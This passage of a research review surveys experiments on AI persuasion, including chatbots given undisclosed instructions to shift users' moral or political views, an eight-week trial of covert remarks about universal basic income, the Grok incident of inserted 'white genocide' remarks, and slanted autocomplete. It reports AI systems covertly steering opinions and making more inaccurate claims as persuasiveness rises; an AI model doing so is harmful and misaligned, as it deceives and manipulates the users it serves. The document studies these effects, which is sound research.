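The content of a warning may also matter. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, telling people which statements were false, after they had read them, more than cancelled the effect of repetition. With simple labels, repetition had no reliable effect in either direction, although this finding rests on only five results. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

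Reminders are another possible remedy. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people of a message's distrusted source just before measuring their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with the message fell by 0.21 SD in this group and rose by 0.11 SD among people who got no reminder, though both estimates are imprecise. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that boosters aimed at memory prolonged the protection from an advance warning. For an AI assistant, this would mean repeating a disclosure whenever the same subject comes up, rather than showing it once at sign-up.

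### A moral chatbot whose effect seemed to grow

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI effect that appears to strengthen with time. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing this aim. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

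Teng and colleagues summarised the results in a persuasion index, which divides the change in a rating by the original rating. For the persuading chatbot, a change in the direction it argued for counts as positive. A person who goes from 8 to 7 after the chatbot argues for leniency scores 0.125.

| Average index | Just after the conversation | Two weeks later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
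| Control chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.021 |

The index for the persuading chatbot nearly doubled, but most of that rise also occurred with the control chatbot. The gap between them grew by only 0.021, much smaller than the standard error of about 0.06 that the reported test implies for the later gap alone. The average ratings also moved a little further in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but neither the stricter nor the more lenient ratings changed significantly between the second and third measurements.

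Even the small growth in the gap is hard to interpret, because Teng and colleagues calculated the two indices differently. The persuading chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, even without persuasion (regression to the mean). Suppose one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4 for this reason alone. The formula for the persuading chatbot counts both changes as successes and gives an average of 0.23. The control formula counts the first as negative and the second as positive, which gives an average of 0.10.

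Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed over the five minutes, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the following two weeks, high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot made more lenient did not change reliably. In this fairer comparison, the gap between persuaded and control ratings narrowed.

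The study also gave participants no discounting cue, meaning a reason to distrust the chatbot, such as being told that it was trying to influence them. They rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Without initial distrust, any later growth in the effect could not have come from distrust fading. The study is better evidence that an effect can last for two weeks, as the effects of open argument with a chatbot sometimes do. But some of the change may have come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, since participants in the control conversations discussed something else.

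In a proper test of the sleeper effect, researchers would tell some participants after the conversation that the chatbot had instructions to change their ratings. Others would have the same conversation without the disclosure, and a control group would discuss the act with a neutral chatbot. There would be a sleeper effect if the disclosure cancelled the chatbot's influence at first, but the informed participants later moved towards the chatbot's position more than the control group did.

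## Chatbots that argue openly

The largest experiments on AI persuasion study chatbots that openly argue for one side of an issue. They show how far opinions move when people give a chatbot their full attention, which is a benchmark for persuasion through incidental exposure. Velez and colleagues' trial included an overt conversation of this kind, which moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. Researchers broadly agree that open argument by chatbots works, but disagree about whether people weigh the evidence a chatbot gives them or are swayed by the amount.

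### The 2025 study of 19 models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, although people could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in final ratings between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

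Conversation changed opinions more than a written message did. A 200-word text by the model GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

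- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Post-training**, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this respect were 3.5 points apart. In another test, a model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it.
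- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible.
- **Personal information.** Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The selection method also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so building a persuasive chatbot doesn't take the resources of a large AI company.

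### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute most of these gains to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Models told to use facts made the most claims and were the most persuasive. Two techniques from psychology, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences), were less persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

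That figure describes differences between instructions, not the effect of a single claim. On average, the models made 5.6 claims and moved opinions by 9.4 points, but 5.6 claims at 0.30 points each would account for only 1.7 points. Either something else about the conversations accounted for most of the shift, or the first few claims moved opinions much more than later ones. The second possibility would matter for incidental influence, since a passing remark usually contains only one or two claims.

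Accuracy often fell as the density of factual claims rose. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

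The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it persuaded people no better. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that requiring chatbots to be truthful could make them less misleading without making them much less persuasive.

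### Debaters and canvassers

Earlier research had found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and none used a model released after early 2025.

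Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

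| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

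For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

Making the AI write shorter, slower messages had a clearer effect. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

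The tie also suggests that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or expressed them better. Across all 13 groups and conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims still predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), but those groups differed in many other ways.

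The last experiment measured behaviour. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect on giving.

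Effects on opinions also shrank. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rerated the political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Weighing evidence or counting reasons

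In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that these results are good news for human rationality. On this reading, people hear relevant evidence and adjust their views, which is the central route to persuasion. Models have no special power over the mind, and psychological tricks matter less than facts. Scientific American reports that chatbots that did not use evidence were less persuasive in a companion *Nature* study on election campaigns, which supports this reading. Participants' ratings also fit. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed the AI down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

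Alternatively, a long list of claims may work as a peripheral cue, as Petty and Cacioppo concluded about uninvolved readers in 1984. Someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes can hardly examine each one, and might rate the arguments as strong just because there are so many. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview about a different experiment, points to similar cues. In that experiment, the AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, and its longer words may have made it seem more authoritative. But the researcher also credits the AI's practical help, such as naming vegan brands, which is a reason rather than a cue.

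*This House Debates AI* (2026), a study of formal debates, gives some evidence that style contributes to persuasion. A model won 51.2% of its debates against human experts. Raters generally scored it above the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

People in the expert study were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This undercuts Stafford's optimism, since evidence is a poor guide to the truth if people can't tell whether it is accurate. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, but they would first have to notice. The result doesn't settle which route people took, though, because a person can think hard about a false statistic and still accept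 it if they can't check it during the conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little persuasion, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person, or people might respond to the number itself. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a chatbot make either 5 or 25 claims, which other people had already rated as strong or weak, while keeping the length and speed of its messages the same. If people weigh the claims, 20 extra weak ones should add little and might backfire, but if people respond to the number, weak claims should help almost as much as strong ones. Researchers could also compare 25 facts supporting one reason with 25 supporting many reasons, because only variety should help a chatbot find the argument that convinces a particular person.

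Varying how much people think would also help. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes an experiment that manipulates whether people process messages by the central or the peripheral route. A distracting task could do this. If the number of claims is a cue, it should affect distracted people more.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to increase elaboration, or how hard people think about a message, by having them reply to a chatbot. In two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819, GPT-4 either showed people one persuasive message or argued with them over six turns. Every version moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and conversation was not clearly better than a single generic message. The 2025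 study of 19 models did find an advantage for conversation, possibly because longer conversations gave models room for more claims, whereas Argyle and colleagues kept the content of the arguments similar across conditions. If so, conversation persuades because it carries more information, and the extra thinking it prompts adds little.

### Arguing back less

Pilot studies by Tomaino help explain why people argue back less when they believe their partner is an AI. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its programming. The chatbot in the main studies always argued against the participant's first opinion, so people had a reason to object but often did not.

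Reduced counterarguing fits neither route perfectly. It means less scrutiny, as in peripheral persuasion, but the person may still be taking in the reasons.

Other studies have not found that it matters whether people think they are talking to a machine. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people's beliefs changed whether or not they perceived their partner as an AI. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published by Tech Policy Press, likewise reports little evidence that the AI's identity drove persuasion. The subject may explain the difference. Evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory's factual claims, but the best time of day to exercise is mostly a matter of preference, and people may argue about it chiefly to win the other person over.

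Speed could also reduce counterarguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and answer each claim. If that were the main source of the AI's advantage, the elaboration likelihood model implies that the AI's effect would fade faster than that of human persuaders. At follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the margin of error on the human figure includes 25%.

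### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. They simulated 6,000 conversations, with language models playing both the user and the assistant. The assistant was instructed to persuade in some conversations and simply answered in the others. Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

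All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. In conversations about mental health, the models shifted towards encouragement and affirmation. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that models persuade mostly by the central route, while people lean towards the peripheral one.

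This conclusion goes further than the data. A route describes how a reader thinks, and the study had no human readers whose opinions could change. The audit counts a statistic about campus counselling as evidence, but someone in distress might accept it only because it sounds authoritative. The list of techniques is also so broad that almost any helpful advice contains one, and long replies have room for more of them than short comments. The audit does show that ordinary answers to these questions are full of reasons, so a slanted remark would look much like the text around it.

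When chatbots were told to persuade, framing (presenting information to favour one view) became 18 percentage points more common in their replies. Prompts for the user to reflect fell by about as much, to under 4% of replies.

### Four conversations over four weeks

Most of these experiments involve one conversation, or several on different issues. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Talk2AI study, in which 770 Italian adults each talked to the same model about the same subject once a week for four weeks. The subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each conversation had ten rounds, and during the first three the website offered ready-made replies that challenged the model, such as asking whether it was sure. After each session, participants rated how convinced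 they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

Participants mostly kept their convictions. Those who began highly convinced rarely moved far, and ratings typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Yet many participants reported that the conversations had changed their opinions to some degree. People can evidently feel influenced without giving up their position, so a survey that asks them whether AI has changed their minds may overstate its effect.

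The stable ratings are little evidence against the large effects of single conversations. Carrillo and colleagues took the first conviction rating after the first conversation, so it already included any immediate effect. The study also had no control group, and its design encouraged people to question the model. Still, it gives no sign that three more weeks of discussion steadily weakened people's convictions.

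Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how much change people reported. Trust can act as a cue, since people who consider a source reliable have less reason to check what it says. But people who enjoy thinking also reported more change, which better fits the central route, where people weigh the arguments. People who trust AI may also simply be more likely to say it influenced them.

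## The eight-week trial of a chatbot that persuaded in passing

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar answer after posting a photograph from a dog show. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions, because its replies kept making nearly identical points and chatbot answers normally vary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a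 chatbot) and to stop staff from changing them without review.

People noticed within hours because Grok's remarks had nothing to do with their questions. A company could make the same kind of change less noticeable by having its chatbot raise a political idea only where it fits the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite the Grok incident as the reason for their 2026 trial, the most direct test so far of whether such remarks change people's views.

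### How the trial worked

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants used the service for paid tasks, such as planning trips, to get used to it. They could also import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

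The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- **Stealth persuasion** (1,422 people). The chatbot had an undisclosed instruction to argue briefly against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI) when a conversation touched on a related subject, and at most once per conversation.
- **Control** (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instruction.
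- **One overt conversation** (632 people). These people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. During the final survey, they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked. In the final survey, they answered three questions about a guaranteed income, including whether they supported payments of $1,500 a month. They then talked to a chatbot and answered the same questions again. People outside the overt group had this last conversation about an unrelated topic. About 81% of each group answered the survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

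The researchers chose UBI because they expected it to favour persuasion. Because American politicians have paid it little attention, many people probably hold their views on it loosely. It also connects naturally with everyday subjects such as jobs, household budgets and the effects of AI on work. And AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies a guaranteed income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

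### How often the remarks reached people

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore made the same two changes to the service for all three groups. On 9 September they put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest, and a week later they added suggested questions about economic and financial topics to the home page. Exposure nearly doubled over the remaining three weeks. The researchers estimate that without these changes, reaching the same number of people would have taken 11 more weeks.

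By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The group had 92,308 conversations in all, or about 65 per person. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person over eight weeks.

Some of these mentions contained hardly any argument. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often described the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. It also found fewer natural places to argue against UBI than for it. A stricter measure counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. By that measure, 44% of the stealth group had at least one such conversation before the final survey opened, and the average across the whole group was 1.2.

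### Effects on attitudes

In the main estimates below, a positive number means movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how large or small the true effect could plausibly be.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same effect in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
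| Yes/no support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth estimate is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never saw a remark about UBI. It passed the preregistered one-sided test for movement in the chatbot's direction (p = 0.025), but its interval just touches zero. The yes/no measure counts support for the payments as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. On that measure, the data are compatible with no effect.

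Seven weekly surveys during the trial each included one question about UBI. None showed a statistically significant effect, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD with no sign of a build-up. The surveys are limited evidence against a build-up because each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02 SD, so a single survey would often miss an effect as small as the final one. Most of the stealth group had also seen nothing about UBI during the first five weeks.

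The remarks moved opponents of UBI by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD. The chatbot made its case for UBI more often than its case against, so this difference may only reflect how often it made each case. In the overt conversation, where delivery was not a problem, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22 SD). People who had trusted the service before the trial moved more than people who had not (0.060 versus 0.021 SD). This is the expected pattern if trust works as a peripheral cue, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

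Both models in the trial could change attitudes in a conversation about UBI, so weak models do not explain the small effect. Before the trial, the researchers had 1,000 people on the survey site Prolific talk to one of the two models about UBI or another topic. DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found Claude models the most persuasive of seven tested on 19,145 people. But only 28% of participants in the trial ever switched to Claude, so most of the remarks probably came from DeepSeek, the less persuasive model.

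### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Part of the gap exists because many people never received the message. Among people who answered the final survey, the stealth instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. Velez and colleagues divided the 0.034 SD effect by this increase and estimated an effect of 0.068 SD on the people reached, provided the instruction did not affect anyone else.

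Only about half of the participants received the remarks, which therefore accounts for a factor of two in the gap between the effects of the remarks and the overt conversation. The overt conversation still moved people about five times as much as the remarks moved those who received them, so limited exposure alone does not explain the difference. The factor of five is uncertain because the interval for the effect on people who received the remarks runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SD. The overt conversation could have been as little as 2.6 times as strong, or many times stronger.

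The remarks were also much shorter. The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. If persuasion grew in proportion to these words, a single remark would have about a quarter of the overt effect, or 0.09 SD, close to the estimate of 0.068 SD. But the people reached had an average of about 2.7 conversations arguing the assigned side, or very roughly 150 words in total, so the same rule predicts an effect of about 0.25 SD. Either later remarks added little, or the effects of early remarks had faded before the final survey. The word count is also a crude measure, since it leaves out sentences that argue about UBI without naming it, and an overt conversation probably contains more of those.

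The data give some support to the idea that the effect faded. The researchers looked separately at people who had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI shortly before the final survey.

| Group | Average effect on everyone assigned (SD) | Effect on those reached (SD) | Overt effect divided by effect on those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered the survey | 0.034 | 0.068 | 5.3 |
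| Opening in the previous seven days | 0.059 | 0.087 | 4.1 |
| Opening in the previous 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

The effect was about twice as large among the 24% of respondents with an opening in the previous day as among everyone reached. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts this if people gave the remarks little thought. The researchers warn against reading these figures as causal, because people who discuss money or work on the day of a survey may differ from those who do not.

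The measurement also favoured the overt conversation, since people answered the questions immediately after it. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD overt effect lasted. In the 2025 study of 19 models, roughly 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the overt effect in this trial faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD. That is still twice the effect on people reached by the remarks, but much less than a tenfold difference.

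If each remark added to the persuasive effect, people who received more of them should have been persuaded more. To test this, the researchers ran participants' pre-trial conversations through the stealth version of the chatbot and counted how often it would have raised UBI. The third of participants with the highest counts went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the first group was no more persuaded. An increase of one standard deviation in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD (−0.045 to 0.038).

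This result is less decisive than it looks, because the extra dose was only about one conversation. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by the average of 1.2 persuasive conversations gives about 0.03 SD per conversation, which is too little for this test to detect reliably. The result does count against a large cumulative effect from a few extra remarks, but nobody in the trial received the dozens of remarks needed to test whether frequent repetition matters.

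### Slanted answers about social media

An earlier experiment on the same service gave a very different result. In late July, before the UBI trial began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Without disclosing it, they instructed the chatbot to stress the benefits of social media for mental health to a random half of the participants. It gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD (0.095 to 0.240), and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks and had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

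Velez and colleagues treat this experiment as close to open persuasion, because participants were assigned to talk about social media. They read whole answers on the topic, whereas participants in the UBI trial were focused on something else and read a sentence or two about UBI.

The slant was hidden in both experiments, though. This suggests that the remarks about UBI had little effect because they were so limited and people had not asked about the subject, rather than because hidden slants are weak. Someone who asks a chatbot a political question and gets a one-sided answer is in much the same position as the participants who discussed social media, since the influence is undisclosed but not incidental.

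Two of the five survey questions accounted for most of the change. After the slanted conversations, people agreed less that heavy use of social media harms young people and that scientists consider it harmful. The change in beliefs about scientists' views lasted longer, staying at about 0.1 SD for most of the next eight weeks. People may have retained a claim about what scientists think longer than a generally warmer view of social media. The researchers did not preregister this experiment. It compares slanted answers with balanced ones, so it does not show how much either changes people's views compared with having no conversation.

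### What users noticed

Users noticed even these occasional remarks slightly. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group agreed more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. Each difference is about 0.13 points on a five-point scale and only just reached statistical significance after correction for testing several questions. People noticed the overt chatbot's persuasion far more, rating it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias than others rated the chatbot in the unrelated conversation.

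The stealth group's trust in the service did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But they were paid for ten conversations a week, so they may have kept using the chatbot even if they liked it less. The weekly surveys may have made the remarks easier to notice, since people who answer a question about UBI every week could start to wonder why their chatbot brings it up.

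Velez and colleagues conclude that a company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but also put users off. As a rough check, they took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention UBI in passing and generated new replies with the instruction to persuade openly. An automated scorer, trained to predict which replies people prefer, rated the original replies 0.41 SD higher on average than the new ones. Where the new reply did not mention UBI despite the instruction, the scores were about the same. No actual users compared the replies.

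The commercial argument may be weaker than the researchers suggest. The drop in willingness to continue was small, even though participants had used the service for only a few months and could have switched to any other chatbot. Someone whose employer has chosen an assistant, or whose phone comes with one, may find it harder to leave.

### How rarely politics comes up

The main obstacle to delivering persuasion in the trial was that few conversations gave the chatbot an opening, even on a subject chosen because it comes up often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political subjects were much rarer. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. The midterm elections came up in about 0.7%, although the trial ended only weeks before the vote.

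Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Conversations that touched at all on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* defined politics more narrowly and found that it made up about half a percent of conversations in April and May, the same share as home furnishing. Most of those political conversations ended in an explanation or analysis, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

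These averages don't show how sharply political conversations increase around elections. Free Systems compared states that held primaries in May with states that voted later and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The increase is much larger for general elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day in November were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in late September. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* quotes a figure of just over 1% for election-related activity in the final weeks of the 2024 campaign.

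Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and the elaboration likelihood model suggests that they would be easier to sway there than on a familiar national issue. But these voters have asked for help and are reading the answer to help them decide, so the social media experiment is a better guide to the risk than the trial of passing remarks.

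All these usage figures come from Claude or from the trial's own service, and people may talk about politics more or less often with other chatbots. Even a small share of a very large number of conversations can involve many people. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to settle the argument over its influence.

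The figures refine Simon's point that getting people's attention is a bottleneck for AI persuasion. A chatbot already has its user's attention, but almost always for something other than politics.

### Reasons the trial may overstate or understate the risk

Several features of the trial should have made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked an issue on which they expected views to be easy to move, paid people to keep talking to the chatbot, and steered them towards economic subjects when exposure was low. They would expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But views of UBI may have been firmer than they expected. Only 7% of participants were neutral before the trial, and the effect was no larger among people with milder views.

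The sample leaned towards politically engaged Democrats. About 52% of participants were registered Democrats and 16% were Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. Engaged people tend to be harder to persuade, so the chatbot might have persuaded a more typical group slightly more.

Other features of the trial limited the chatbot's influence. Its instruction was restrained, and the models had not received the persuasion training that increased effects in the 2025 study of 19 models. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the remarks began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive content. An assistant that someone has relied on for years without such a warning might have more influence. Velez and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot could have a larger effect if it drew on biased sources, which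 their trial did not test.

The chatbot also always argued against the person's existing view. A company that wanted more support for UBI would send the same message to everyone, including people who already leaned toward supporting it. The message might strengthen their support or make them more likely to act on it, but the trial could not measure either effect.

The trial's most important limit for the wider question is the kind of message it tested. Each remark explained what UBI is and gave a reason for or against it in one or two sentences. People therefore met short arguments in passing, rather than purely peripheral cues such as a favourable choice of words, a flattering comparison or a familiar name. The researchers did not measure whether readers briefly weighed the reasons or ignored them. The results are good evidence that a few brief arguments about an unrequested topic do little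 to change political views over eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the effect of slanted wording in text that people are already reading closely, or of a slant that runs through most of an assistant's answers.

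## Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Autocomplete suggestions can reach people while they are putting a view into words, whereas participants in the trial of passing remarks read a sentence or two about a policy while focused on something else. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research by testing whether slanted suggestions change what people write and what they think afterwards.

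Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

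People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote unaided. Their own opinions also changed, though less, in the survey that followed. Among people with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

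Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The slant in their writing was larger among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also appeared, to a lesser degree, among those who took four to six minutes. Few noticed the bias. Only 10% of people whose view the assistant supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed.

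The experiment had two limitations. The researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. The control group also never saw the assistant's arguments, so reading them alone might have produced the whole shift.

### The 2026 experiments on contested issues

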